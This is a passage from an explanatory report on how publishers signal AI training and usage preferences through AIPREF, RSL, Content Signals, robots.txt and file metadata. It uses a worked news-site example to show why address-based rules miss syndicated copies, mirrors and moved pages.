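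Publishers can also use RSL to limit a licence by country and by class of user: commercial, non-commercial, education, government or personal. The RSL Technical Steering Committee applies these classes to whoever runs the automated process, regardless of the eventual audience, so a company that trains a homework helper for schools is probably a commercial user. Payment can be a single purchase, a subscription, or a fee for each crawl, each training use or each AI output. A publisher can also ask for a contribution or a credit with a link, or for nothing. A licence with no `payment` element is free, so a publisher that forgot the element in its licence for `/articles/` would give the training rights away.

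When several AIPREF statements cover the same file, a developer applies the combining rule to each category separately:

1. If any statement disallows the use, the result is "disallowed".
2. Otherwise, if any statement allows it, the result is "allowed".
3. Otherwise, the preference is unknown.

Suppose robots.txt contains `train-ai=n, search=y` for the storm page, and the server sends `train-ai=y, ai-use=n` in the page's header. Together, these statements disallow training and AI use but allow search. The rule applies regardless of who made each statement. If a hosting platform writes `train-ai=n` by default and the shop owner sends `train-ai=y`, the platform's refusal prevails, even if the shop owner owns the text. The draft allows "some other means of resolving conflicts", but the shop owner would have to arrange that with each developer.

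### Borderline uses

| Use | AIPREF | RSL | Content Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a chatbot | `train-ai` | `ai-train` | `ai-train` |
| Fine-tuning a spam filter | none | `ai-train` | `ai-train` |
| Testing a finished chatbot | `ai-use` | `ai-all`, perhaps `ai-input` | perhaps `ai-input` |
| Retrieval for an answer | `ai-use`, with an exception | `ai-index` and `ai-input` | `ai-input` |
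| Distillation | unclear | `ai-all`, perhaps `ai-train` | perhaps `ai-train` |
| Training a search engine's ranking model | `search` | `search` or `ai-train` | `search` or `ai-train` |

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of texts, for example to make it write like a newspaper. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), a participant suggested adding a note that training includes LoRA. The September draft has no such note, but the extra weights are learned parameters too, so a developer would struggle to argue that LoRA falls outside `train-ai`.

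Some participants at the same meeting feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for classification and later uses it to generate text. The September draft partly deals with this, because it exempts only models used exclusively for non-generative tasks. The exemption would end once the developer offered the model as a chatbot, but the training would already be over.

Evaluating a model does not change its weights. If a developer has a finished chatbot summarise the 600 articles and scores the summaries, the articles are input to a generative model and `ai-use` applies. RSL lists model evaluation under `ai-all` but under none of its narrower labels, so a publisher who prohibits only `ai-train` has not prohibited evaluation. Using the scores to choose between two versions of a model is harder to classify. The articles then influence which weights are released, but the developer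 has not used them to modify any weights, so `train-ai` probably doesn't apply.

In retrieval, a chatbot looks up pages and reads them before it answers. RSL separates storing a page in the system's database (`ai-index`) from giving it to the model (`ai-input`). AIPREF has no label for storage, so a developer might keep a page in its index despite `ai-use=n`, as long as no generative model reads it. Participants agreed in April that if the developer later trains on the retrieved text, the training preference also applies.

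AIPREF's exception covers content that the user provides directly. Keller and Thomson's draft leaves open whether pasting a web address counts. EDRLab, a non-profit that works on e-book standards, notes that Adobe's image tool Firefly checks the preferences attached to content that users bring, since its professional customers want to avoid legal trouble. It contrasts this with a translation tool for personal use, where the same check would stop a reader from translating a page whose owner had refused AI use. The exception seems right for an uploaded file, but it would be easy to abuse if it covered pasted addresses, because a user could paste the address of any page that a site has closed to chatbots.

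None of the vocabularies mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher is given the storm article and generates 20 questions and answers from it, and the student is trained on those. The first step is `ai-use`. For the second, the publisher can argue that the developer used a reworded version of the article to modify the student's weights. The developer can answer that a preference applies to a file, and that the questions and answers are a new file. The publisher's argument is stronger when the article was part of the teacher's input, and much weaker when it appeared once among billions of pages in the teacher's training data.

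A disputed part of the draft would require anyone who distributes a trained model to pass on the preferences attached to its training material. The working group hasn't decided whether to keep it. Even if it does, a company that buys only a teacher model's answers would receive no preferences with them, because the requirement applies to the model itself.

Search engines now use AI to rank pages and match queries. In AIPREF, `search=y` allows this internal processing, including the training of models used only for search, and it overrides `train-ai=n` and `ai-use=n`. Results must link to the page, any excerpts must help users judge its relevance, and the label does not cover summaries. RSL has no such override. One of its examples forbids `ai-all` and is meant to leave ordinary search open, yet the definition of `ai-all` includes "indexing" and "retrieval" by AI systems. A cautious search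 engine with an AI ranking model could therefore decide to leave the site out. A publisher can reduce this risk by prohibiting `ai-train`, `ai-input` and `ai-index` individually instead of `ai-all`, although it would remain unclear whether the search engine may train its ranking model on the site.

### Why the AIPREF group could not agree in 2025

The working group planned to finish by the end of summer 2025. According to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), the group's July draft had five categories: automated processing (which included all the others), AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search.

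The AI use category caused the most disagreement. Publishers wanted it because a reader who gets a summary from a chatbot may never visit the site. They also thought they still had some leverage over such uses, whereas many considered the damage from training already done. Developers generally wanted to limit the vocabulary to training and called the category too broad. Public-interest groups objected that a category covering any input to any AI model could include automatic captions for deaf users or a library's search tool, and would give websites control over readers that copyright never gave them.

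The editors answered that preferences do not bind anyone, and added examples of who might reasonably ignore them, such as archives and users with accessibility needs. This did not persuade the critics, who expected lawmakers to make the preferences binding and pointed to the EU's Code of Practice. Open Future replies that the Code's commitment on robots.txt concerns only the training of general-purpose models. That is a good answer about the Code, but lawmakers could still pass a broader law later. The chairs saw no path to consensus, so on 8 August they told the editors to remove AI use.

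Keller reports that the dispute over search began when publishers complained that the dominant search engine would not let them appear in search results without also supplying AI summaries. Developers that run search engines replied that they could not offer even ordinary results for a page if its owner refused every use of AI. Both claims can be true, because a search engine may need AI to rank a page without needing to summarise it. The present definition of `search` relies on that difference, but it does not oblige search engines to offer publishers the choice. EDRLab reports that dominant engines say they will drop pages whose owners allow search but refuse AI input.

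The catch-all category divided the group for a different reason. Generative AI had arrived before publishers could refuse it, so supporters wanted a way to refuse the next unexpected use. In the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), co-chair Suresh Krishnan argued that site owners could opt out of everything and then allow only uses they understood. Opponents feared that a broad refusal would also block harmless uses nobody had thought of. In the IETF mailing list thread *AI Processing*, one participant asked how a catch-all "no" for `/foo` would differ from `Disallow: /foo`. One difference is that a usage preference could also apply to copies developers already have.

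In September the chairs issued a last call, the final request for objections before a document moves on, but it failed. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains that one basic objection was that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so a preference about AI resembles a preference about whether programmers may use Python. At a meeting in Zürich, the group tried instead to define uses by their results, with a category called AI Output for anything an AI system presents to its users, but they did not agree on that either. Keller and Thomson's December draft kept only two categories, foundation model production and search, and barred later extensions from adding a category broader than the existing ones.

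Publishers kept asking for a label for retrieval. In April 2026 they told the group that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic and that chatbots attributed garbled "Frankenstein recipes" to their sites. Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft still had categories only for training and search, but the AI use category returned in September. It is narrower than the 2025 version because it covers only generative models and excludes content the user provides, which meets part of the accessibility objection. The bar on broader categories is also gone, but no catch-all has returned, and the draft states that its contents do not reflect consensus.

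### Why a crawler's name is a poor substitute for a use

Without an agreed vocabulary for uses, many sites block crawlers by name, but a crawler's name often doesn't correspond to a single use. In a 2024 position statement, IBM listed four uses for the public data it crawls: pre-training, fine-tuning, instruction-tuning (training a model to follow instructions) and retrieval. A site that can only block or admit such a crawler by name can't allow retrieval without also allowing the other three uses.

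A rule that names a crawler can allow or block more uses than the publisher intends. If news.example blocks GPTBot but admits Common Crawl's CCBot, a developer can train on the archived copy without sending a crawler to the site. If it blocks CCBot as well, it also shuts out a linguist who uses the archive to study how newspapers write about storms. Blocking by name also misses any crawler the publisher has not listed, as DPG Media found in the Amsterdam case. The shared entry `__usage_ai-training` avoids this by naming a use instead of a crawler, but it covers only training.

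### News.example's wishes in each vocabulary

Suppose the publisher also wants all four sections to appear in search results but doesn't want chatbots to use any of them to answer questions. It still wants to sell training rights for `/articles/` and refuse them for the other sections.

| Vocabulary | What the publisher writes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| AIPREF | `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y` for the whole site | the offer to sell; the refusal for non-generative models; any control over AI indexes |
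| Content Signals | `search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no` for the whole site | the offer to sell; any separate control over AI indexes |
| TDMRep | `tdm-reservation` set to 1, with a link to a policy | the difference between search, answers and training, unless the crawler reads the policy |
| RSL | two licences for `/articles/`, and one for search elsewhere | details such as "one model only", which need a contract |
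| Crawler names | a `Disallow` group for each known AI crawler | the offer to sell; any choice between uses of one crawler; all unknown crawlers |

RSL comes closest. For `/articles/`, the publisher needs separate licences because search is free and training is not:

```xml
<content url="/articles/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search</permits>
    <payment type="free"/>
  </license>
  <license>
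    <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
    <payment type="purchase">
      <custom>https://news.example/ai-licence</custom>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

Neither licence lists `ai-input`, so neither permits using the content in chatbot answers. If the publisher put `search` and `ai-train` in one licence with the purchase price, search engines would have to pay as well.

The publisher can use RSL for the offer and AIPREF for the refusals, since developers may read only one of them. In the EU, it should also add a sentence that expressly reserves its rights under Article 4. Content Signals includes one, and RSL has one in its optional default terms, as Keller notes, but AIPREF has none. EDRLab argues that any AIPREF signal in robots.txt is enough to reserve rights, but that argument is hard to accept when the file's only signal is `train-ai=y`.

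## Testing whether a path covers the works it is meant to cover

A publisher can write a path rule without mistakes, choose the right label for each use, and still apply its terms to the wrong works. Some works under the path may belong to people who never agreed to the terms, and copies of others may sit at addresses the path doesn't match. To test a path, a publisher or developer lists the works that the terms should cover and counts two kinds of error:

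- Overclaimed works: works under the path that the licensor cannot license.
- Missed copies: copies of covered works that the path does not reach.

### The two counts on news.example

Suppose freelancers wrote 120 of the 600 articles under `/articles/` and kept the training rights. The publisher's licence then matches 600 pages but is valid for only 480 (80%). Suppose also that each of the 200 reports under `/wire/` appears on nine other sites that subscribe to the same agency. The publisher's "no training" rule then applies to only 200 of the 2,000 copies (10%).

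| | Licence for `/articles/` | Prohibition for `/wire/` |
|---|---|---|
| Works under the path | 600 | 200 |
| Overclaimed works | 120 | 0, because the agency authorised the publisher |
| Works validly covered | 480 (80%) | 200 (100%) |
| Copies of those works on the web | 480, if no other site carries them | 2,000 |
| Missed copies | 0 | 1,800 |
| Copies reached | 480 (100%) | 200 (10%) |

Overclaimed works do the most harm when the terms grant permission. A developer that pays for a licence to `/articles/` and copies everything there will hold 120 articles that the publisher had no right to license, and may not find out until a freelancer's lawyer contacts it.

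Missed copies weaken a refusal most, because a developer can obey the rule for `/wire/` and still train on all 200 reports. They also reduce the value of a licence, because developers would have less reason to pay news.example for its own articles if other sites ran them without terms.

Percentages of pages can misstate how much of the text a group of works makes up. If the freelance articles are 20% of the pages under `/articles/` but are three times as long as the staff reports, they make up 43% of the words. A developer that pays by volume should therefore count words as well as pages.

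A publisher can check every contract for a small site but has to take a random sample for a large one. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen articles are overclaimed, the total for all 600 is probably between 75 and 165. That range is precise enough to show that the publisher should not promise that it owns everything under the path.

### Other people's material on the same page

The figure of 480 is based on one work per page. Suppose readers have commented under 150 of the 600 articles, including 30 of the freelance ones. The publisher can license everything on a page only if the page has neither a freelance article nor comments, which leaves 600 − 120 − 150 + 30 = 360 pages, or 60%.

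A path rule cannot separate a comment from the story above it when both arrive in one HTML file from one address. A live blog has the same problem, since one page may mix entries by reporters, agencies and readers. The publisher could load the comments from a separate address, such as `/comments/storm`, and write a rule for that path.

The number of usable pages also depends on the developer's software. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, built a dataset of 122 million documents from German university websites and set their text extraction program to leave out comments. A developer that did the same with news.example would again have 480 usable pages, provided the program recognised every comment.

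Even a single file can need permission from several people. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music track with several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and samples from another musician. If the site operator has permission from everyone except the songwriter, the track still counts as overclaimed.

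Third-party material can usually be identified by bylines, picture credits and agency initials, and a program can list the pages that embed videos or posts from other hosts. But a page without a credit may still contain third-party material, because newspapers often cut the agency's name when they edit its reports. An auditor should compare the sampled pages with the contracts and the agency's feed.

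### Syndicated copies and mirrors

Newspapers reprint agency reports, share stories with sister titles and buy syndicated columns, so the same text may appear at several URLs on the day it is published. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often this happens by comparing the first 2,000 characters of 200,000 English articles drawn at random from CC-News, a collection of news pages from 2017 to 2019.

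In the sample, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many of the near-copies were in the rest. Of the 12,243 groups of near-copies, 7,550 involved two outlets and only 835 involved more than five, so a report on ten sites, as in the news.example figures, is more widely copied than most. Sampling also makes the groups look smaller than they are.

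To find out why texts matched, Metales and colleagues labelled 150 pairs, using an AI assistant for the first draft and checking some of its labels by hand. In 27 pairs the outlets shared only standard text, such as a login notice. The other 123 divide as follows:

| Reason for the match | Pairs | Who could add terms to the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Same news agency report | 52 | each of the agency's clients |
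| Outlets with the same owner | 40 | the owner, on all its sites |
| Other syndicated material | 22 | the buyer, if its contract requires it |
| Same press release | 8 | each outlet, though whoever issued it usually wants copies |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 | the aggregator |

A publisher can deal with the second group on its own by putting the same rule on every site it owns, but it needs other sites' help with agency reports. Each additional client that adds a rule for the 200 wire reports brings another 200 copies under the agency's refusal, so four more sites would raise the share of copies covered from 10% to 50%. The agency is best placed to arrange this because it has contracts with all ten sites, while news.example has none with the other nine.

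Duplication also varies widely between news markets. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that a standard deduplication step removed 22.4% of the documents in an Armenian text collection, but only 0.9% of those in a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. These figures may include copies within one site, but they show that a publisher should measure duplication in its own articles instead of relying on an average.

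Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what happens when a developer applies opt-outs by domain and copies remain elsewhere. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every document whose site blocked any of a list of crawlers in January 2025. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens. They then looked for runs of 50 words that also occurred in documents from three sites:

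| Source of the matching text | Documents with a match before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

For the New York Times, the share fell by only a quarter. Fan and colleagues inspected the remaining matches and found that many came from republished articles. Some of the 50-word matches may be lawful quotations rather than copies of whole articles, so the table doesn't give the number of missed copies. It does show that removing a domain leaves much of its text in the corpus.

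Fan and colleagues found that Medical Xpress, a health news site, had itself republished the matching text from other sources. Matching text at two addresses therefore doesn't establish which site has the original, or whether either site owns it. An auditor who assumed that Medical Xpress owned the text would record the matches as missed copies when they were really overclaimed works.

A mirror is a copy of all or much of a site on another host. Some site operators run mirrors for speed or backup, and other people make them without permission. A mirror that copies every file to the root of its own host also copies robots.txt, so the terms still cover the copied pages. If the mirror puts the files in a folder, as in `mirror.example/news/articles/storm`, crawlers ignore the copied robots.txt because they look for that file only at the root. Moving it to the root would not make the terms apply,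 because a rule for `/articles/` doesn't match a path that begins with `/news/`.

The publisher's server logs can't show any of these copies, because visits to them go to other servers. The publisher can search the web for a distinctive sentence from each sampled article and count the hosts where it appears. A developer with a large corpus can make a similar count for every document in it. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a training pipeline that records how many domains each document appears on.

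Text matching finds edited reprints but not rewrites. When Metales and colleagues removed credits, openings and the last 30% of 200 articles, their program still linked 92% of the results to the originals. It linked none of the versions that three language models had reworded. That failure matters less for this test because copyright doesn't protect facts, so a rewrite that takes only the facts isn't a copy. A close paraphrase may still infringe, and an auditor would have to read the texts to find it.

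Hutiri and colleagues consider it "unachievable" to opt out every instance of a work. That is true for a popular photograph, which strangers repost daily. The claim seems too pessimistic for an agency that knows its ten clients and can require them all to publish the same refusal, though copies made by others would remain.

Deduplication makes the missed copies more important. It can remove most of a corpus, as in *CuraWeb* (2026), where it reduced 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion. If a developer keeps one of the ten copies of a wire report at random, there is a 90% chance that it won't be the one on news.example.

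### Page addresses and file addresses

When a reader opens a page under `/photos/`, the browser fetches the page from news.example and the picture from img.cdn.example. The reader sees the picture at the page address, but a server stores it at a separate file address. This is common. The HTTP Archive, which studies how websites are built, describes a page as a base HTML file with further content from the main domain, its subdomains and other companies' domains. If each of the 100 pages under `/photos/` shows one picture, the publisher's path rule covers all 100 pages but none of the picture files.

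Lee and colleagues studied the consequences for CommonPool. Its curators took image tags and captions from pages in Common Crawl but kept only the address of each image file, so anyone checking whether an owner refused AI training must start from the file's host.

The study examined samples with English captions from two of CommonPool's smaller releases, which contain 12.8 million and 128 million samples. In the larger of the two, 47.7 million English samples could still be downloaded. The study looked for consent both in the samples and on the websites that hosted the files.

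For the websites, they grouped the file addresses by base domain, so that `i.pinimg.com` and `i-h1.pinimg.com` both counted as `pinimg.com`. The 50 largest domains supplied about 45% of the samples. Two people read the terms of service of each domain and recorded what kind of service it was, what use it allowed and whether it prohibited scraping. These are the results for the smaller release:

| Finding about the file's host | Share of samples in the top 50 domains |
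|---|---|
| Terms prohibit scraping without mentioning AI | 57.1% |
| Terms prohibit both scraping and AI | 3.2% |
| Terms allow only personal, research or non-commercial use | 33.4% |
| Terms set no licence for the content | 46.9% |
| Host is a content delivery network | 27.1% |
| Host is a website hosting service | 18.6% |

Sites whose terms prohibit scraping supplied 60% of the samples from the top 50 domains, or roughly a quarter of all the English samples. The study did not cover the terms of domains outside the top 50.

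The 60% also measures refusals by hosts, which may differ from those of owners. Almost half of the samples in the top 50 domains came from delivery networks and hosting services, which store files for customers. Lee and colleagues give the example of `amazonaws.com`, whose terms cannot fully reflect those of the website that shows the picture. A photographer who welcomes AI training may use a host that bans scraping, or one who refuses it may use a host without a ban, so the true share of refusals could be lower or higher than 60%.

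The study collected non-empty robots.txt files from 81,273 of the 96,436 hosts it checked within the top 50 domains. GPTBot was named in the files for 578,498 samples, and 93.1% of those samples came from hosts that blocked it from their entire site. But people who download CommonPool's images normally use a tool that doesn't identify itself as GPTBot. A rule for GPTBot has no effect on such a tool, even if the person using it goes on to train a model.

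The robots.txt files for 353,324 samples named CCBot, and most of these barred it from the whole host. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hosts added these rules after Common Crawl had archived the pages, since Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. Another explanation is possible because Common Crawl only had to fetch the page, not the image, to record the image tag. It may never have requested anything from the image host, so a rule there could have been in place all along without keeping the image's address out of CommonPool.

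Lee and colleagues searched the samples' captions for copyright notices, used text recognition to look for notices in the images, and read the copyright field that cameras and editing programs can store in a file. In the larger release, they found at least one of these signs in 1.22 million samples, or 2.55% of the English samples they could download. Because the full dataset is 100 times as large, they estimate that it contains about 122 million such samples.

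Of the 1.22 million images, 1.09 million had the notice in the file's copyright field and only 98,555 had it in the caption. Very few had it in both, and a developer who checked only captions would have found about 8% of these images. A copyright notice is weaker evidence than a refusal to allow training. The search terms included the names of Creative Commons licences, so some of the 122 million images may be free to use under conditions. Copyright normally protects images without a notice too.

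Lee and colleagues recommend that curators publish the page address along with the file address. A developer could then read the terms of both hosts. This would help with news.example's pictures, but the page address doesn't identify the owner, because any blog can display a picture from img.cdn.example by linking to the file. The picture in CommonPool might have come from such a blog, and the page address would then lead to the blogger's terms. Keller points out that a dataset may still include content that a site has closed to crawlers if another site without such rules links to or embeds it.

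A publisher can check whether its terms cover the files on its pages by opening a few pages in a browser and listing the hosts that deliver the pictures, recordings and PDFs. It should test the addresses of those files against its terms, as well as the page addresses. Terms embedded in an image file would stay with it when it is copied, but some sites strip them out.

### Addresses that move, disappear or change their content

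A developer often looks up terms long after the crawl, using the address it recorded, so the result depends on what has happened to that address since.

| Change on news.example | Result when a developer looks up the old address |
|---|---|
| The publisher moves `/wire/budget` to `/agency/budget` and replaces the rule for `/wire/` with one for `/agency/` | no rule matches `/wire/budget` |
| An editor puts a new story at `/articles/storm` | the terms apply to a text the developer doesn't have |
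| The publisher deletes an article and sends visitors to the front page | the page seems to exist, but contains something else |
| The publisher gives up the domain and a stranger buys it | the stranger's terms appear for all 1,000 old addresses |

The last change could turn a refusal into an apparent permission. If the new owner of news.example published `train-ai=y` for the whole site, an automated check would show training on the old wire reports as allowed, although the new owner has no rights in them. A developer can avoid this by comparing the date the domain changed owners with the date of capture.

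Redirects can also remove a refusal, and this loss is harder to notice. A crawler that requests `/wire/budget` and is redirected to `/agency/budget` has to apply the rules for the second address. If the publisher moved the reports but forgot to write a rule for `/agency/`, the refusal no longer covers them. Hutiri and colleagues mention redirects among the weaknesses of robots.txt for this reason. After a move, the publisher should have rules for both paths, since new crawls will record the new address and old datasets still contain the old one.

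Such changes are frequent. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) found that about 27% of the addresses on German university sites changed each year between 2013 and 2021. If a licence listed all 600 articles by exact address and news.example changed at the same rate, 438 of the listed addresses would remain after one year and about 320 after two. A news site may well be more or less stable than a university site. A general path such as `/articles/` is less affected by these changes than a list, as long as the articles stay under it.

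Idahl and colleagues tested how much of their university dataset was still online. On 3 August 2026 their program tried the original addresses of 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDF files. Weighted to represent the whole dataset, the results were:

| | Web pages | PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Still downloadable, all crawls | 36% | 40% |
| Captured in February 2013 | 19% | 18% |
| Captured in June 2025 | 75% | 83% |
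| Same text as in the archive | 5% | 8% |

The program followed the current robots.txt, so some of the missing pages may still exist but be blocked by a newer rule. The test in the last row is also strict, because a page fails if only the date at the top has changed, and reading the same PDF twice can produce slightly different text. A looser comparison that allowed small changes still found a close match for only about 9% of the web pages. Today's terms at an old address will therefore often appear with a page that has changed considerably since the capture.

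A status code is poor evidence that a work is still at its address. Web servers send the code 200 to report success, but many also send it when the requested page doesn't exist. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random, non-existent paths from about 1,500 sites in October 2026, and 13.1% of those that answered returned 200. Some served their front page.

Zhang also tried 4,795 addresses cited in a set of expert-reviewed AI answers. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% were dead. Including error messages, substitute pages and parked domains returned with a success code raised the figure to 16.0%. To catch such pages when testing `/articles/`, an auditor can request a nonsense address such as `/articles/x7f3k9` and compare the response with the sampled pages. Redirects to the front page and very short texts are also warning signs.

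Query strings can give one work many addresses. Search Engine Land describes a product page that visitors can reach with or without tracking parameters in the address. A rule for `/articles/` covers `/articles/storm` with or without the parameters, but counting each address as a separate work inflates the total, and a developer that pays per address could pay several times for one article.

The effect is worse on sites that use the query string to select content. If news.example served everything from addresses such as `/story?id=4711`, its articles and wire reports would share the path `/story`, and no path-only rule could distinguish them. A rule for `/*section=wire` would work only if every link to a wire report included `section=wire`, but the server would probably deliver the same report without it.

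A canonical tag, a line in the HTML that gives a page's preferred address, can help an auditor group these variants. Search engines treat the tag as a hint and may choose another address, and a developer can treat it as a hint too. If the terms for a variant and the preferred address differ, the developer should find out why before relying on the more permissive terms.

### Archives, bulk downloads and apps

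A developer can obtain the publisher's articles without contacting news.example. *Infini-News* (2026) offers 1.3 billion processed news articles from Common Crawl and keeps duplicates so that the number of times a story appears reflects how widely it was syndicated. The publisher can't block such a download or send a header with it, because the download doesn't come from its server. Its path rules can still apply, but only if the developer looks up each article's address.

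Old archives may also predate the terms. The crawls behind Idahl and colleagues' dataset began in 2012, when there were no machine-readable reservations for text and data mining. They publish only addresses and metadata, because it is unsettled whether EU law lets them redistribute the texts. Users fetch the texts again with a program that first checks the current robots.txt, because the old captures have no such reservations to filter by. This respects refusals made since the crawl, but the check can't show what a work's owner wants if the address is dead or now belongs to somebody else.

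The publisher may create further copies itself. A news app usually requests its stories from a separate host, perhaps at `https://api.news.example/v2/stories/4711`, where the rule for `/articles/` doesn't apply. If the app offers all 480 validly licensed articles at second addresses like this one, the path covers 480 of 960 copies. Newsletters, feeds, printable editions and library subscription databases create more copies.

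Copies of articles outside the publisher's website, such as those in its app or a library database, are easy to overlook because the website looks complete without them. To find them, the publisher can start with its contracts and its own software, and list every way its articles are distributed. Where it controls the host, as with the app, it can publish a robots.txt or send terms in a header. For a library database, it needs a clause in the contract. González Otero identifies networks, catalogues and online marketplaces as other places where a creator's own robots.txt doesn't help.

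### Where paths work well

A path works best when a site's owner holds the rights to everything on the site and publishes it nowhere else. Suppose a company's own staff write a technical manual and draw its diagrams, and the company keeps all of it under `manual.example/guide/`. The company can license every work there and no other site carries a copy, so both counts are zero. One line covers the whole manual, including pages the company hasn't written yet. Attaching terms to each page separately would add work without covering anything more.

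Specialised sites may come close to this. Idahl and colleagues compared the German documents from their university crawls with three other large collections of German text and found no likely near-copy of 88% of the documents. Those collections cover only part of the web, so copies may exist elsewhere. A university would probably do worse on overclaimed works, since its sites contain texts by staff, students and outside publishers.

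Path rules also suit a site operator who wants to reduce the load on its server. If crawlers slow news.example down by requesting thousands of old forum pages, `Disallow: /forum/` addresses the problem regardless of who owns the posts or where else they appear.

A publisher can also improve its result by arranging its paths by rights holder; most newspapers arrange them by subject. News.example could put new freelance articles under `/freelance/`, leave staff reports under `/articles/`, and offer a licence for `/articles/` alone. Moving the 120 existing freelance articles would break links and leave old datasets with the old addresses, so it would be safer to leave them in place and prohibit training on each one by its exact address. In RSL, a rule for an exact address takes precedence over the broader licence. The publisher would then be offering 480 articles, all of which it can license.

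## Attaching terms to the work instead of its address

A publisher can rearrange its paths to keep freelance articles out of a licence, but that doesn't help with the nine other sites that run the agency's reports, or with a picture that somebody has saved and posted on a blog. For those copies, either the terms have to be attached to the work, or a developer has to recognise the work and look up its terms. Publishers can try methods ranging from a header sent by their own server to a registry that doesn't need an address.

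### Headers sent with the file

A publisher can put its AIPREF preference in the header that its server sends with a picture:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: image/jpeg
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, this preference applies to the content the server delivered, not to the resource, which is whatever the address identifies over time. Suppose news.example publishes its own storm report at `/articles/storm` on Monday and sends `train-ai=n` with it. On Tuesday, an editor replaces the report with an official storm warning and changes the header to `train-ai=y`. The `n` still applies to a copy made on Monday. A developer that kept only the address with its copy and checked it on Wednesday would find `train-ai=y` and wrongly apply it to Monday's report.

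Headers also solve some problems that path patterns can't. If a site serves everything from addresses such as `/story?id=4711`, the software that assembles each page can identify which stories came from the agency and send the refusal only with those. A server can also send a header with a PDF file, which has no HTML to hold a tag. To cover the pictures on img.cdn.example, the publisher needs a delivery company that lets customers set their own headers.

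But the header isn't part of the file. If a reader saves the picture and posts it on a blog, the blog's server sends its own headers or none. A developer that starts from Common Crawl's plain-text files has to go back to the WARC record to find the refusal.

### Terms inside the page or the file

Because RSL allows terms in the HTML around a single work, the agency could supply each report to its clients with a block like this:

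```html
<article>
  <script type="application/rsl+xml">
    <rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
      <content url="https://agency.example/reports/budget">
        <license><prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits></license>
      </content>
    </rsl>
  </script>
  ...
</article>
```

The `url` attribute contains the report's canonical URL, which here is on the agency's own site. All ten client sites can therefore publish the same refusal for the report, whatever paths they use. The block also distinguishes the agency's report from a staff comment on the same page, which a path rule can't do.

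Embedding the terms in a `script` block works only if every client's software leaves the block in place. Even then, programs that extract text from web pages normally discard `script` elements first, so a developer has to read the terms before extracting the text.

A publisher can also put RSL terms in the metadata of a picture or an e-book, again with a canonical URL. A developer that finds the picture on a blog can follow the URL back to the publisher. Nobody checks the URL, though, so a pirate can replace it. The address may also have stopped working or changed owners by the time a developer follows it.

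For photographs, the most common metadata format comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a set of caption, creator, credit, rights and source fields in the image file. IPTC and the PLUS Coalition, which standardises picture licensing terms, added a Data Mining property to the standard. Its values include "allowed", "prohibited", "prohibited for AI training", "prohibited for generative AI training" and "prohibited except for search engine indexing". A photographer without a website can set the value once in an editing program and export every picture with it. Many photographers already fill in neighbouring fields. Most of the copyright notices that Lee and colleagues found in CommonPool were in the file's copyright field.

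The IPTC fields are unsigned, so anyone with an image editor can change them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a format that makes such changes detectable. An editing program computes a hash of the picture, a short code that depends on every byte, and adds it to a list of statements about the file. It then signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture or a statement.

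The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has defined a statement for this list that allows or refuses AI training. The signature shows who made the refusal, but not whether the signer owns the picture. Anyone can also delete the whole list, which leaves a photograph with no sign that it ever had terms. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from a German technology association, puts the number of images signed for this purpose at fewer than 50.

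Signing can also reveal people's identities. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the C2PA-enabled editing software had asked for a name, email address and country during installation. A picture agency can avoid much of this risk by signing in its own name, which a photographer who works alone can't do.

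### How much metadata survives

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) measures how much metadata remains in images on news sites. On 1 November 2026, it crawled 477 sites in 122 countries and analysed 7,350 images, of which 9.9% had any IPTC metadata and 0.54% had C2PA data. The average score for preserving metadata was 5.1 out of 100, and it had not exceeded 6.2 since the first run in June.

Metawatch examines published images without comparing them to the originals, so some of the other 90% may never have had metadata. But news agencies generally fill in these fields before they send out a photograph, which suggests that most of the loss happens later. IPTC's *About Metawatch* explains that sometimes the publisher strips the metadata and sometimes a content delivery network does so automatically. News publishers are therefore partly responsible for removing photographers' terms.

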